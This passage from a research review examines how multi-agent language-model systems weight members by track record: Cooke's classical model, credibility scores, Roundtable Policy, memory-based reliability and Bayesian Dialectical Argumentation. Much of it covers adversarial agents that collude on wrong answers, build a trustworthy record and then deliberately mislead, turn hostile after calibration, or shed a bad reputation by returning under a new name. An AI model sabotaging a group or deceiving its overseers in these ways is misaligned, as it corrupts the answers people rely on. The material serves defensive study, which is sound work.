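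With only forty answers on record, the agent's true accuracy when it states 0.95 confidence could plausibly lie between 0.45 and 0.74, which corresponds to weights from −0.22 to 1.03. Here the peers should win even at the top of that range. With six right out of ten, the range would be 0.31 to 0.83, and at 0.83 the agent should win. Estimating an accuracy of 0.60 to within five points takes about 370 answers at that one level of confidence. A common safeguard against infinite weights is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every group, so that three right out of three becomes 0.80 instead of 1.

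Fitted mappings make better use of a short record because they draw on answers at every level of confidence. Platt scaling, for example, fits an S-shaped curve with only two parameters. Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as confidence rises, and it merges neighbouring groups that break this rule. Suppose an agent was right on 15 of 20 answers at 0.80, 11 of 20 at 0.90, and 24 of 40 at a higher confidence. Its accuracy goes from 75% to 55% to 60% as confidence rises, so isotonic regression merges all three groups and assigns each a value of 50 / 80 = 0.625. Isotonic regression needs more data than Platt scaling but can fit records that an S-shaped curve cannot. In Lin and Hooi's debates, Platt scaling of stated confidence helped more than histogram binning did.

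### Cooke's method for human experts

People who combine expert forecasts faced the same problem decades earlier. In 1988, Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a solution now known as the classical model, which Colson and Cooke (2018) describe in *Expert Elicitation*. Experts estimate quantities that matter to a decision but that nobody can check yet. They also answer seed questions, whose answers the analysts already have or will soon get. For each quantity, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time.

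The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose ranges were accurate would do at least this badly by chance. On ten seed questions, about one true value should fall outside the expert's range. The chance that three or more do so is 0.07, for four or more it is 0.01, and for five or more 0.002. The full score also takes account of whether the truth was above or below the middle estimate. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, set out the calculation. The true values should fall below the range, in its lower part, in its upper part and above it in proportions p of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If the observed proportions are s and there are M seed questions, the analyst computes

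2M × sum of s × log(s / p)

over the four intervals. The result is zero for a perfect match, and a standard statistical table (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom) turns it into a probability. Counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1 give 0.83, the best possible score with ten questions. Counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3, typical of someone whose ranges are too narrow, give 0.002.

The information score measures how concentrated an expert's estimates are, compared with spreading the probability evenly over the plausible range. An expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the best combined forecast on the seed questions.

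Sharp but wrong forecasters lose weight because, within one study, calibration scores typically differ by several orders of magnitude, while information scores differ by a factor of only about three. In *A novel approach for evaluating contact patterns and risk mitigation strategies*, 27 teachers answered questions about English primary schools during the COVID-19 pandemic. One teacher had an information score of 2.64 but a calibration score of four in a billion. Another scored 1.57 for information and 0.18 for calibration, and received more than ten million times as much weight.

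In 15 of 33 studies that Colson and Cooke review, the method gave all the weight to a single expert when each expert's weight was the same for every question. Influence is then as concentrated as in capture, but the expert has earned it by performing well on questions with known answers instead of claiming it.

The calibration score is also rough. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical ranges on ten questions, but one also got four middle estimates exactly right. That expert scored lower, 0.39 against 0.83, because of how the calculation counts exact hits. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into the difference between two scores when both are above about 0.05.

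### Cooke-style weights for language models

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, apply the idea to multiple-choice questions, where an agent gives a probability for each option instead of a range. They keep the seed questions but drop the classical calibration score, information score and cutoff. Instead, they take the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the right option, average it over the seed questions in one subject, and use

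weight = exp(average log probability),

rescaled so that the agents' weights add up to 1. The group's forecast is the weighted average of the agents' probabilities.

Suppose two agents each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. The careful agent gives its answer a probability of 0.8, the overconfident one gives its answer 0.99, and both spread the rest evenly over the other options. The method weights them 0.61 and 0.39. If they disagree, the careful agent's answer wins by 0.49 to 0.43, whereas with equal weights the overconfident agent's answer would win by 0.53 to 0.40. But the method doesn't correct the 0.99 itself, so the overconfident agent would still win if the careful agent gave its answer only 0.7 on this question.

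Colson and Cooke warn against weights based on likelihood, the probability an expert gave to what happened, because such weights reward overstated confidence. Zheng and Zhang's weights are also based on likelihood, but averaging removes most of the incentive to overstate. If the weight were the product of the probabilities, an agent with a true belief of 0.7 on a two-way question would maximize its expected weight by reporting 1. With an average over 20 seed questions, the best report is about 0.71, before the rescaling.

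The main test used seven models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-OSS-20B and two versions of Qwen 3.5. The questions came from selected subjects in MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten answer options. A fifth of the questions in each subject served as seeds. Overconfident errors are wrong answers given with confidence above 0.7, reported as a share of all questions. The Brier scores sum the errors over every option, so they can't be compared with those in earlier sections.

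| | MMLU: accuracy | Brier score | Overconfident errors | MMLU-Pro: accuracy | Brier score | Overconfident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 93.50% | 0.143 | 3.27% | 87.97% | 0.231 | 3.29% |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 93.62% | 0.122 | 5.92% | 85.52% | 0.263 | 11.23% |
| Majority vote | 92.27% | 0.143 | 3.20% | 84.22% | 0.259 | 4.97% |
| Equal average | 92.10% | 0.166 | 1.68% | 83.81% | 0.277 | 1.76% |
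| Weights from accuracy | 92.72% | 0.157 | 1.75% | 85.30% | 0.264 | 1.82% |
| Cooke-style weights | 94.27% | 0.139 | 1.65% | 87.78% | 0.231 | 1.82% |

Cooke-style weights gave higher accuracy than every other way of combining the models. On MMLU-Pro, however, Claude alone was slightly more accurate than the group of seven, and on MMLU, Gemini alone had a better Brier score. The weights mostly kept the weaker models from lowering the group's performance. With only the three strongest models, the group reached 88.03% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 87.77% for Claude on the same questions and 86.99% for a majority vote.

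The weights contributed little to the low rate of overconfident errors, since an equally weighted average had about the same rate. Averaging several forecasts lowers the group's confidence, so fewer answers, right or wrong, have confidence above 0.7.

The weights mattered more when Zheng and Zhang added five artificial agents to the three strongest models. These agents were reliable in most subjects but confidently wrong in economics. A majority vote got 71.6% of the economics questions right. Accuracy rose to 84.7% with one overall weight per agent and to 88.9% with separate weights for each subject. An agent's overall record hides this fault because its correct answers in other subjects offset its errors in economics.

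Separate records for each subject are also shorter. In the seven-model group on MMLU-Pro, subject weights based on five seed questions per subject gave 85.9% accuracy, compared with 86.5% for one overall weight. With fifty questions per subject, subject weights gave 87.4% and the overall weight 86.8%. Records are easier to lengthen for models than for people. Human experts tire, so studies typically ask them about ten seed questions, but an operator can ask a model hundreds.

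### Credibility scores when most agents are hostile

A record can also grow while the group works. In Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, every agent starts with a credibility score, for example 0.5. After each task, the group gets a reward between −1 for a bad answer and 1 for a good one. A judge, GPT-4o mini, then reads the discussion and estimates how much each agent contributed to the group's answer. The stated rule is

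new score = old score × (1 + learning rate × contribution × reward).

With a learning rate of 0.1, an agent's score falls from 0.5 to 0.48 if the agent contributed 40% of a wrong answer. A coordinating model receives each agent's answer and score, then writes the group's answer.

The paper's examples follow a slightly different rule, which counts only the difference between an agent's contribution and an equal share of 0.2. In one example, the group gave a wrong answer. An agent that had ended on the right answer lost credibility because the judge put its contribution at 0.25. Another agent never gave the right answer but gained credibility because its contribution was only 0.15. Scores of this kind measure an agent's influence on the group's results rather than whether the agent was right.

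The main tests used two honest agents and three saboteurs prompted to introduce subtle errors, all running small models. Giving the coordinator the scores raised accuracy by 5 to 51 percentage points in all but one of the reported comparisons, where accuracy fell by 7 points. On school mathematics, a majority vote did better than the coordinator using the scores, even though most of the voters were saboteurs. The honest agents had persuaded some of the saboteurs to accept the right answer, so the attack was weaker than it would have been with three hostile votes out of five.

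On mathematics and statistics questions from MMLU, accuracy stayed at about 31% whether one, two, three or four of the five agents were hostile, while the compared methods never exceeded 24%. However, 31% is only about six points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The scores also depend heavily on the judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with a small Llama model as the judge, the scores fluctuated and accuracy dropped sharply. Even GPT-4o mini often rewarded faulty programs in a coding test, despite having a reference solution. A stronger judge would help, but they acknowledge that it might then be simpler to have the judge do the task itself.

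### Roundtable Policy's graded history

Yao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Roundtable Policy*, keep a running average for each agent on each kind of task. A committee of language models grades every answer from −100 to 100 and states how uncertain it is about the grade. After round j, the record becomes

(1 − 1/j) × old average + (1/j) × new grade,

with the same update for the uncertainty. An aggregating model then reads all the answers, along with each agent's record, and writes a new one.

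On nine kinds of science questions, these answers scored 13.0% higher than the average single model. They also beat the best single model for each kind by 1.4 to 6.2 points on eight of the nine kinds. In biology, the group scored below eight of its nine members. Yao and colleagues attribute this to high uncertainty and disagreement among the models, and note that combining answers cannot correct errors the agents share.

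It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the record. Mixture-of-Agents, which keeps no record, gained 13.4%, and a majority vote gained 5.0%. Writing a new answer from several drafts may therefore explain much of the improvement, although Roundtable Policy used only about a third as many tokens as Mixture-of-Agents. The aggregator seems to use the record, because the group did worse than the average single model with one round of history and improved with longer histories.

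The same kind of committee builds the record and scores the final answers, so the system could be learning the graders' preferences. Four other small models, used as replacement graders, also ranked Roundtable Policy first on the science questions, but two of them ranked Mixture-of-Agents above it on research proposals. The original graders agreed much less with each other on proposals (rank correlation of 0.15 to 0.26) than on the questions (0.64 to 0.72).

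### Remembering similar debates

A long-run average cannot show that an agent is unreliable in one particular situation. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Remember and Reweight*, have each agent store past debates, including who was right, and retrieve a few that resemble the current one. To judge a peer, the agent compares the peer's current reply with its replies in those debates:

reliability = sum of (similarity × 1 if right, 0 if wrong) / sum of similarities.

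If the similarities are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 and the peer was right only in the first two debates, its reliability is 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75. A program labels the peer's reply as high confidence if this reliability is above 0.55, and as low confidence if it is below 0.45. Otherwise it adds no label. An answer counts as right if it matches the benchmark's answer key, and the memory stays fixed during testing.

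The retrieved debates also go into the agent's own prompt. The table shows the two uses of memory separately, for three agents debating for up to three rounds. The average for Gemma without labels is the mean of its four benchmark scores, because the published average of 47.9% does not match them.

| Average accuracy on four benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over nine answers | 59.3% | 70.6% | 47.6% |
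| Plain debate | 57.1% | 77.1% | 48.4% |
| Past debates in the prompt, no labels | 58.5% | 76.8% | 49.0% |
| Labels only | 57.6% | 78.2% | 48.4% |
| Both | 60.7% | 78.0% | 50.5% |

Labels alone added at most about one point to plain debate. Labels and past debates together added one to four points, on a total of 753 test questions. The labels had a clearer effect when most agents started with a wrong answer. In such debates on engineering questions, agents running Qwen2.5-7B abandoned a right answer 41% of the time without labels and 26% with them. Labels reduced such switches in nine of the twelve combinations of three models and four benchmarks.

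The design limits the labels in two ways. The agents in each group run the same model, so their long-run records should differ little, and the labels mainly reflect how well that model has done in similar situations. The retrieval rule also favours debates in which the retrieving agent ended up right. Its peers were probably right more often in those debates too, so the reliability estimates may be too high.

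### When a good record misleads

All these methods need someone to learn which past answers were right. Seed questions avoid this because their answers are already known, but using them assumes that performance on them carries over to the real questions. Hanea and Nane call this one of the classical model's main assumptions and advise asking seed questions in the same subject and format as the real ones. According to Colson and Cooke, general-knowledge questions do not work for human experts because they do not predict performance in the expert's own field. A language model may also have seen public benchmark questions in training, which could make it look more reliable than it is on new ones.

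A record also has to belong to the agent that is answering now. A company can update the model behind an unchanged name, and the operator can change its prompt. Claude Opus's Brier score on ConfidenceBench improved with each version, so even an honest agent's record can be out of date. A hostile agent can discard a bad record by returning under a new name. If newcomers start with a reputation score of 0.5, an agent benefits from doing this as soon as its own score drops below 0.5. A lower starting score removes this advantage but also penalizes honest newcomers.

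Random grading errors do less harm than mistakes the grader shares with the agents. A grader that is wrong at random 10% of the time makes an agent with an accuracy of 0.9 appear to have an accuracy of 0.82, and one with 0.6 appear to have 0.58, which narrows the gap but keeps the order. If the grader has the same misconception as most of the group, the one agent that answers correctly loses credit. Asking the agents to rate each other is unlikely to help. In studies of human experts that Colson and Cooke cite, peer rankings reflected experience and publications but not measured performance.

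An agent can use its record against the group even when every answer is graded correctly. Suppose an agent answers 100 easy yes-or-no questions and gets 98 right, while its two peers are each right 80% of the time. Its weight is 3.89 and theirs add up to 2.77, so it decides every vote. It then deliberately answers an important question wrong and wins the vote, even if both peers are right. Its record is now 98 out of 101, and its weight is still 3.49. It can win five such disputes in a row before its peers outvote it. The patient attacker in Abedini and colleagues' study exploited fixed trust scores in much the same way.

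The operator could count older results less. If each new result makes up 10% of the record, one failure lowers the agent's recorded accuracy from 0.98 to 0.88 and its weight to 2.01, so it loses the second dispute. But an honest agent would lose influence just as quickly after one unlucky mistake, and the group would still get the first important question wrong. Separate records for easy and important questions would help if the operator could tell them apart in advance and had graded enough important ones. An agent could still get around this by answering important questions correctly too until it chose to mislead.

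Limiting every agent's weight protects even the first important question. If the limit is 2.20, the weight for an accuracy of 0.9, the agent cannot overrule both peers. Assuming independent errors, the limit lowers the group's accuracy on ordinary questions from 98% to 95.4%, but raises it from zero to 64% on a question where the agent lies. If the agent lies once in a hundred questions, the limit is worthwhile when that question matters more than about four times as much as an ordinary one.

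## A council with persistently wrong members

Capping an agent's weight limits the harm it can do, but an agent that is wrong most of the time can be useful, because its support for an answer is evidence against that answer. Stan and Napoletano use this idea in Bayesian Dialectical Argumentation (BDA), a way of combining answers that does not use stated confidence. BDA uses questions with known answers to estimate the reliability of each member of a council, or small group of agents. It then uses those estimates to interpret the whole discussion.

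### From moves to evidence

The main council had three members: Google's Gemma-3-27B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano. Each first proposed an answer on its own, with reasons and a stated confidence. In each of two further rounds, every member saw the earlier moves and made one of its own:

- A proposal puts forward an answer and counts for that answer.
- A challenge disputes another member's move and counts against the answer that move supported.
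- A concession accepts another member's move and counts for that member's answer.

On a yes-or-no question, a move against one answer counts as a move for the other. A member that proposes yes, challenges a peer's no and then concedes to that peer has made two moves for yes and one for no. In practice, 34% of members' moves were concessions and only 4% were challenges.

A program uses the labelled questions to calculate the share of each member's moves that favoured the right answer. Without hostile members, these shares were between 0.68 and 0.74 on two-way questions. The remaining steps are arithmetic and need no more model calls.

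The calculation doesn't use the members' stated confidences, so an agent gains no extra weight by reporting 1.0. When Stan and Napoletano shuffled all the confidences across 4,500 recorded discussions, no result changed, as the design guarantees. But the guarantee applies only to a finished discussion. During the discussion, a confident argument can still change what other members say next.

### Negative weights

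If each member makes one move on a two-way question, BDA reduces to the log-odds vote. A member that is right 20% of the time has a weight of log(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39, so its support for an answer counts against that answer. An honest member that is right 65% of the time has a weight of 0.62.

Suppose the right answer is yes. The honest member says yes, and two members with a reliability of 0.2 say no. A majority vote would choose no. Under BDA, yes has a total of 0.62 and no has −2.77, so yes wins with odds of about 30 to 1. If the pair then persuades the honest member to say no, the total for no is −2.15 and the total for yes is zero. The group then answers yes, with odds of 8.6 to 1, although none of its members did.

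If the three members err independently, this vote is right 85% of the time. A majority vote of three honest members, each 65% accurate, would be right only 72% of the time. A reliably wrong member helps the group more than a moderately reliable one, provided that the operator knows which members are reliably wrong.

BDA's simple version adjusts these weights according to how each member compares with the council's average. In one recorded discussion, two hostile members had reliabilities of 0.21 and 0.29, and the honest member had 0.60. Their plain log-odds weights would have been −1.32, −0.90 and 0.41, but the program gave them −0.55, −0.24 and 1.12. The honest member gained weight because its reliability was well above the average. The hostile pair argued for "false", but the right answer was "true". The honest member gave in during the second round and returned to "true" in the third.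 BDA chose "true" with a confidence of 0.89, and two thirds of the evidence came from the hostile members' moves.

The full version also learns which wrong answers a member tends to give. In an invented example, a hostile member answers medical questions with yes, no or maybe. It says no to 75% of the questions whose correct answer is yes, 30% of those whose correct answer is maybe, and 5% of those whose correct answer is no. If the three answers are equally likely beforehand, then when this member says no, the correct answer is 68% likely to be yes and 27% likely to be maybe. The simple version would treat yes and maybe as equally likely.

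Adding up log-odds treats each piece of evidence as independent. Berend and Kontorovich identify this method with naive Bayes. Several moves by one member are not independent, so the full version also shrinks the total by a factor fitted to the labelled questions. The shrinking made the most difference on questions with more than two options. On MMLU, the simple version had a calibration error of 0.183 and the full version 0.063.

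### Results without an attack

The table covers 4,500 trials on two-way questions with no hostile members. The last column gives the Brier score each method would have had if it had always reported its overall accuracy.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with a flat report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 0.160 | 0.212 | 0.195 |
| Vote weighted by stated confidence | 73.2% | 0.117 | 0.202 | 0.196 |
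| Best single member | 74.4% | 0.067 | 0.182 | 0.190 |
| Logistic stacking | 75.1% | 0.120 | 0.194 | 0.187 |
| BDA, simple version | 75.1% | 0.016 | 0.181 | 0.187 |
| BDA, full version | 75.8% | 0.017 | 0.173 | 0.183 |
| ArgLLMs | 78.8% | 0.165 | 0.199 | 0.167 |

The members stated an average confidence of about 0.83 but were right 73% of the time. Weighting votes by stated confidence did not improve accuracy, and the resulting group confidence was less informative than a constant 0.73.

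BDA's confidence is much better calibrated, but the low ECE overstates how informative it is. The full version improved on a flat report by only 0.010. The simple version beat the majority vote by 1.7 points (95% interval 1.0 to 2.4), but its lead over the best single member could be due to chance.

ArgLLMs, which does not use the council, was the most accurate method. One model writes arguments for and against each answer, and a stronger model scores those arguments. The extra calls cost about $0.0015 per question.

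BDA's calibration is also easy to match. Stan and Napoletano used the labelled questions to recalibrate the majority vote with isotonic regression, which cut its ECE from 0.160 to 0.006. After the same recalibration, ArgLLMs had the best Brier score as well as the best accuracy. On questions with more than two options, a plain majority was slightly more accurate than either version of BDA. There is little reason to prefer BDA when every council member is honest.

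Stan and Napoletano say that about 25 labelled questions are enough. But they also describe refitting the reliabilities on four fifths of the questions at a time, so the results above may have used more. In a separate test on two-way questions, the full version reached 74.1% accuracy with 25 labels, but its ECE was 0.086, about five times the figure in the table. So 25 labels may be enough for choosing answers, but apparently not for the best calibration.

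### One or two hostile members

In the attack, one or two of the three members received the right answer in their prompt, with instructions to argue for the most defensible wrong answer. During the discussion, they had to challenge anyone who defended the right answer, concede to allies and otherwise behave like ordinary members. The same members were hostile on every question, including the labelled ones.

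An earlier version of the attacker repeated its proposal in every round and made about three moves per question, while honest members made one. BDA's simple version scored 99.6% against this attacker because BDA reversed the same wrong answer three times. Stan and Napoletano recognized that this made their method look better than it was and replaced the attacker.

The table compares BDA with four other ways of getting an answer from the same discussions. Mixture-of-Agents has a stronger model read the members' replies and write the answer. The screened majority drops members that did no better than chance on the labelled questions. Logistic stacking is a regression, fitted on the same labelled questions, that weights each member's moves for and against an answer. PubMedQA asks medical research questions with the answers yes, no and maybe.

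| Accuracy with one / two hostile members | Two-way questions | PubMedQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 57.3% / 36.9% | 44.2% / 20.9% | 67.1% / 43.3% |
| Mixture-of-Agents | 56.1% / 48.3% | 38.0% / 22.7% | 73.3% / 66.1% |
| Screened majority | 75.1% / 66.1% | 59.6% / 57.0% | 76.7% / 68.3% |
| BDA, simple version | 79.4% / 73.4% | 60.8% / 47.1% | 73.3% / 69.8% |
| BDA, full version | 81.2% / 89.2% | 74.4% / 84.0% | 75.2% / 72.1% |
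| Logistic stacking | 81.4% / 86.5% | 72.2% / 75.3% | 81.3% / 74.3% |

With two hostile members, the full version answered 89.2% of two-way questions correctly, against 36.9% for a majority vote. The majority-vote figure looks too high. A majority of three can be right only if at least one hostile member is right, and each hostile member's first answer was right only 13% of the time, so the vote should be right at most 26% of the time. Missing answers and tie-breaks may explain the difference.

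Recalibration brought the majority vote's ECE down to almost zero here by matching its confidence to its low accuracy, but it left the answers unchanged, so they were wrong just as often. If a two-way answer had a calibrated confidence of 0.37, an operator could choose the other answer, but would still be right only about 63% of the time.

Logistic stacking matched the full version on two-way questions with one hostile member, and it led on MMLU by six points with one hostile member and two points with two. It probably led on MMLU because the letters A to D have no consistent meaning across questions, so there is no pattern of wrong letters to learn. To check this, Stan and Napoletano shuffled the answer labels on every question. With two hostile members, the full version's score fell from 84.0% to 74.0% on PubMedQA, close to stacking's score, and hardly changed on MMLU.

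### Why accuracy can rise under attack

The full version scored 75.8% on two-way questions when every member was honest and 89.2% when two were hostile. The hostile members had been told the right answer, so their opposition to it revealed it. Each one opened with the wrong answer 87% of the time, so choosing the opposite of either one's opening answer would have been right 87% of the time.

This gain would probably disappear with real attackers, who usually have no answer key. A model that argues against its own best guess is wrong only as often as that guess is right. Reversing the model's answer recovers its guess, so at best the group gets what an ordinary member would have contributed.

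An attacker who understood the method would also avoid being wrong so consistently. Stan and Napoletano simulated this by replacing a chosen share of two members' moves in recorded discussions with wrong ones. In one set of simulations the same two members were hostile throughout, and in the other the program picked a new pair for each question.

| Share of moves replaced | Same pair: majority | Same pair: full BDA | Changing pair: majority | Changing pair: full BDA |
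|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.4% | 75.8% | 73.4% | 75.8% |
| 20% | 68.0% | 71.4% | 67.4% | 65.6% |
| 40% | 59.6% | 69.1% | 56.2% | 55.4% |
| 60% | 48.0% | 69.7% | 41.0% | 59.9% |
| 80% | 34.4% | 80.3% | 23.2% | 71.6% |
| 100% | 16.3% | 94.7% | 5.5% | 81.1% |

Against a fixed pair, BDA does worst when about half of the pair's moves are wrong. The pair's accuracy is then close to chance, so its moves carry little information in either direction, and the group depends on its one honest member.

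Rotating hostility is harder to handle because every member has the same mixed record. If honest members are right 70% of the time and the program replaces 40% of the hostile pair's moves, each member is right about 51% of the time overall. Their records then give BDA almost no information, and it does no better than a majority vote. If the program replaces all of the pair's moves, each member is right only about 23% of the time, so the full version reverses the entire council. The simple version, which scored 30.4%, can't do this because it compares members with the council's average, and they all match it.

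### When honest members give in

In the live attacks, the discussion usually made BDA less accurate. Stan and Napoletano refitted both versions of BDA using only the opening answers, and accuracy was higher than with the whole discussion in 11 of 12 comparisons. With two hostile members on two-way questions, the simple version scored 93.3% from the opening answers and 73.6% from the whole discussion. The full version dropped less, from 93.6% to 89.2%.

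The later rounds did harm because hostile members won over honest ones. With one hostile member, honest members switched to its answer 11% of the time on two-way questions, 19% on PubMedQA and 3% on MMLU. Some may have switched because the questions were hard, not because they were persuaded. Even without an attack, discussion helped little on two-way questions, where it corrected 185 of BDA's 4,500 answers and made 168 correct ones wrong.

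Mixture-of-Agents was more vulnerable because its final model evaluates the arguments afresh each time, with no record of who made them. In one psychology question, both hostile members argued for the same wrong option, the honest member switched to it, and the final model chose it too. The simple version of BDA still chose the right option.

How easily honest members give in depends on the models. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) ran five-round debates among three agents and looked at hard mathematics problems that every honest agent had first answered correctly. With Llama-3.1-70B, at least one honest agent ended up wrong on 13.6% of these problems when no agent was hostile, and on 30.8% when one agent defended a prepared wrong answer. With GPT-4.1, the figures were 8.7% and 9.1%. Replacing one of the honest Llama agents with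 a different model, gpt-oss-120b, reduced the 30.8% to 6.1%.

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found even less persuasion. Three of five agents colluded on a wrong answer, and a coordinating model chose the group's answer after one round of debate. Across all set-ups, at most 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one. This figure may understate the effect, because in one published example both honest agents changed from the right answer to "inconclusive" and "ambiguous", which may not have been counted as wrong.

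When all the models were GPT-4o, the group still missed 28.3% of the questions it would otherwise have answered correctly, so most of that loss must have occurred when the coordinator chose between the answers. With GPT-6 Astra, the group missed two of 61 such questions (3.28%). BDA's council used much weaker models, so discussion may do less harm in a newer council.

### Learning reliability without labels

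An operator without labelled questions could try to infer which members are reliable from how often they agree with each other. The classic method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, starts by treating the majority's answers as correct. It scores each member against them, recalculates the answers with those scores as weights, and repeats until nothing changes.

On questions with two possible answers, agreement alone cannot show which side is right. Suppose two hostile members are right 10% of the time and an honest one 70%, and all err independently. The hostile members agree with each other on 82% of questions, and each agrees with the honest member on 34%. These rates would be the same if the pair were instead right 90% of the time and the third member 30%.

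When two of the three members were hostile, the method started from that hostile majority and settled on the wrong one of these two explanations. In one run, it was right 17.5% of the time, while the mirror-image solution would have been right 82.5% of the time. A more sophisticated starting point from *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) led to the same result. BDA benefits from labelled questions mainly because a few of them are enough to determine which explanation is correct.

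More answer options should make reliable members easier to identify, because members who make independent mistakes are less likely to agree on the same wrong answer. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, prove that with at least three fixed options, agreement between members can reveal how reliable each one is, even if they all do worse than chance. But the proof assumes independent errors, and colluding members deliberately choose the same wrong answer. On MMLU with two hostile members, the unlabelled method agreed with a hostile member on all 1,500 trials and was right on 0.1% of them.

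Without a hostile majority, labels may add little. When Rozza and colleagues combined nine small models on 1,560 questions, weights learned from agreement scored 76.9%, against 76.2% for weights learned from labels. But the group's confidence averaged 0.991, well above its accuracy, so it would need recalibration before anyone relied on it. Small councils are riskier. With three honest members, the unlabelled method in Stan and Napoletano's test copied one of them on every question and scored 65.9%, below a majority vote.

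### Late hostility and changed tactics

BDA assumes that members keep behaving as they did on the labelled questions. Stan and Napoletano tested what happens when two members turn hostile, either partway through the labelled period or after it.

| Labelled questions on which the pair was already hostile | Simple version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | below a majority vote |
| 20% | 45% | 26% |
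| 100% | 72% | 90% |

If the pair turns hostile only after the labelled period, BDA gives both members positive weights and follows them. The simple version then scores 17%, below the 36.9% reported for a majority vote and close to the 20.5% scored by a version of BDA that weights every member equally. Trusting the pair therefore did little more harm than failing to distrust it. The full version recovers more slowly because it has more to learn about each member, and it overtakes the simple one only when the pair has been hostile for about 60% of the labelled questions.

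Regular refitting shortens the time a council is exposed to members that turn hostile. An operator can also compare each member's pattern of answers on a new set of labelled questions with its earlier pattern. In the tests, the change was more than twice the normal variation when the pair had been hostile for a fifth of the new set, but indistinguishable from noise at a tenth. Both methods require the operator to keep labelling new questions. *DynaTrust* (2026) takes a related approach to agents that turn hostile later, updating trust in each agent as the group works.

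Hostile members can also change which wrong answers they give. Stan and Napoletano fitted BDA to one tactic and tested it on another, where the two tactics were giving random wrong answers and giving the most defensible ones. The full version of BDA scored 84.2% on PubMedQA when the attackers kept giving the most defensible wrong answers. After a change of tactics, its accuracy on PubMedQA and MMLU fell to between 53% and 58%. Logistic stacking scored 31.9% on MMLU in one case. The simple version of BDA scored between 53% and 71% after a change, because it records only how often a member is wrong, not which wrong answers the member tends to give.
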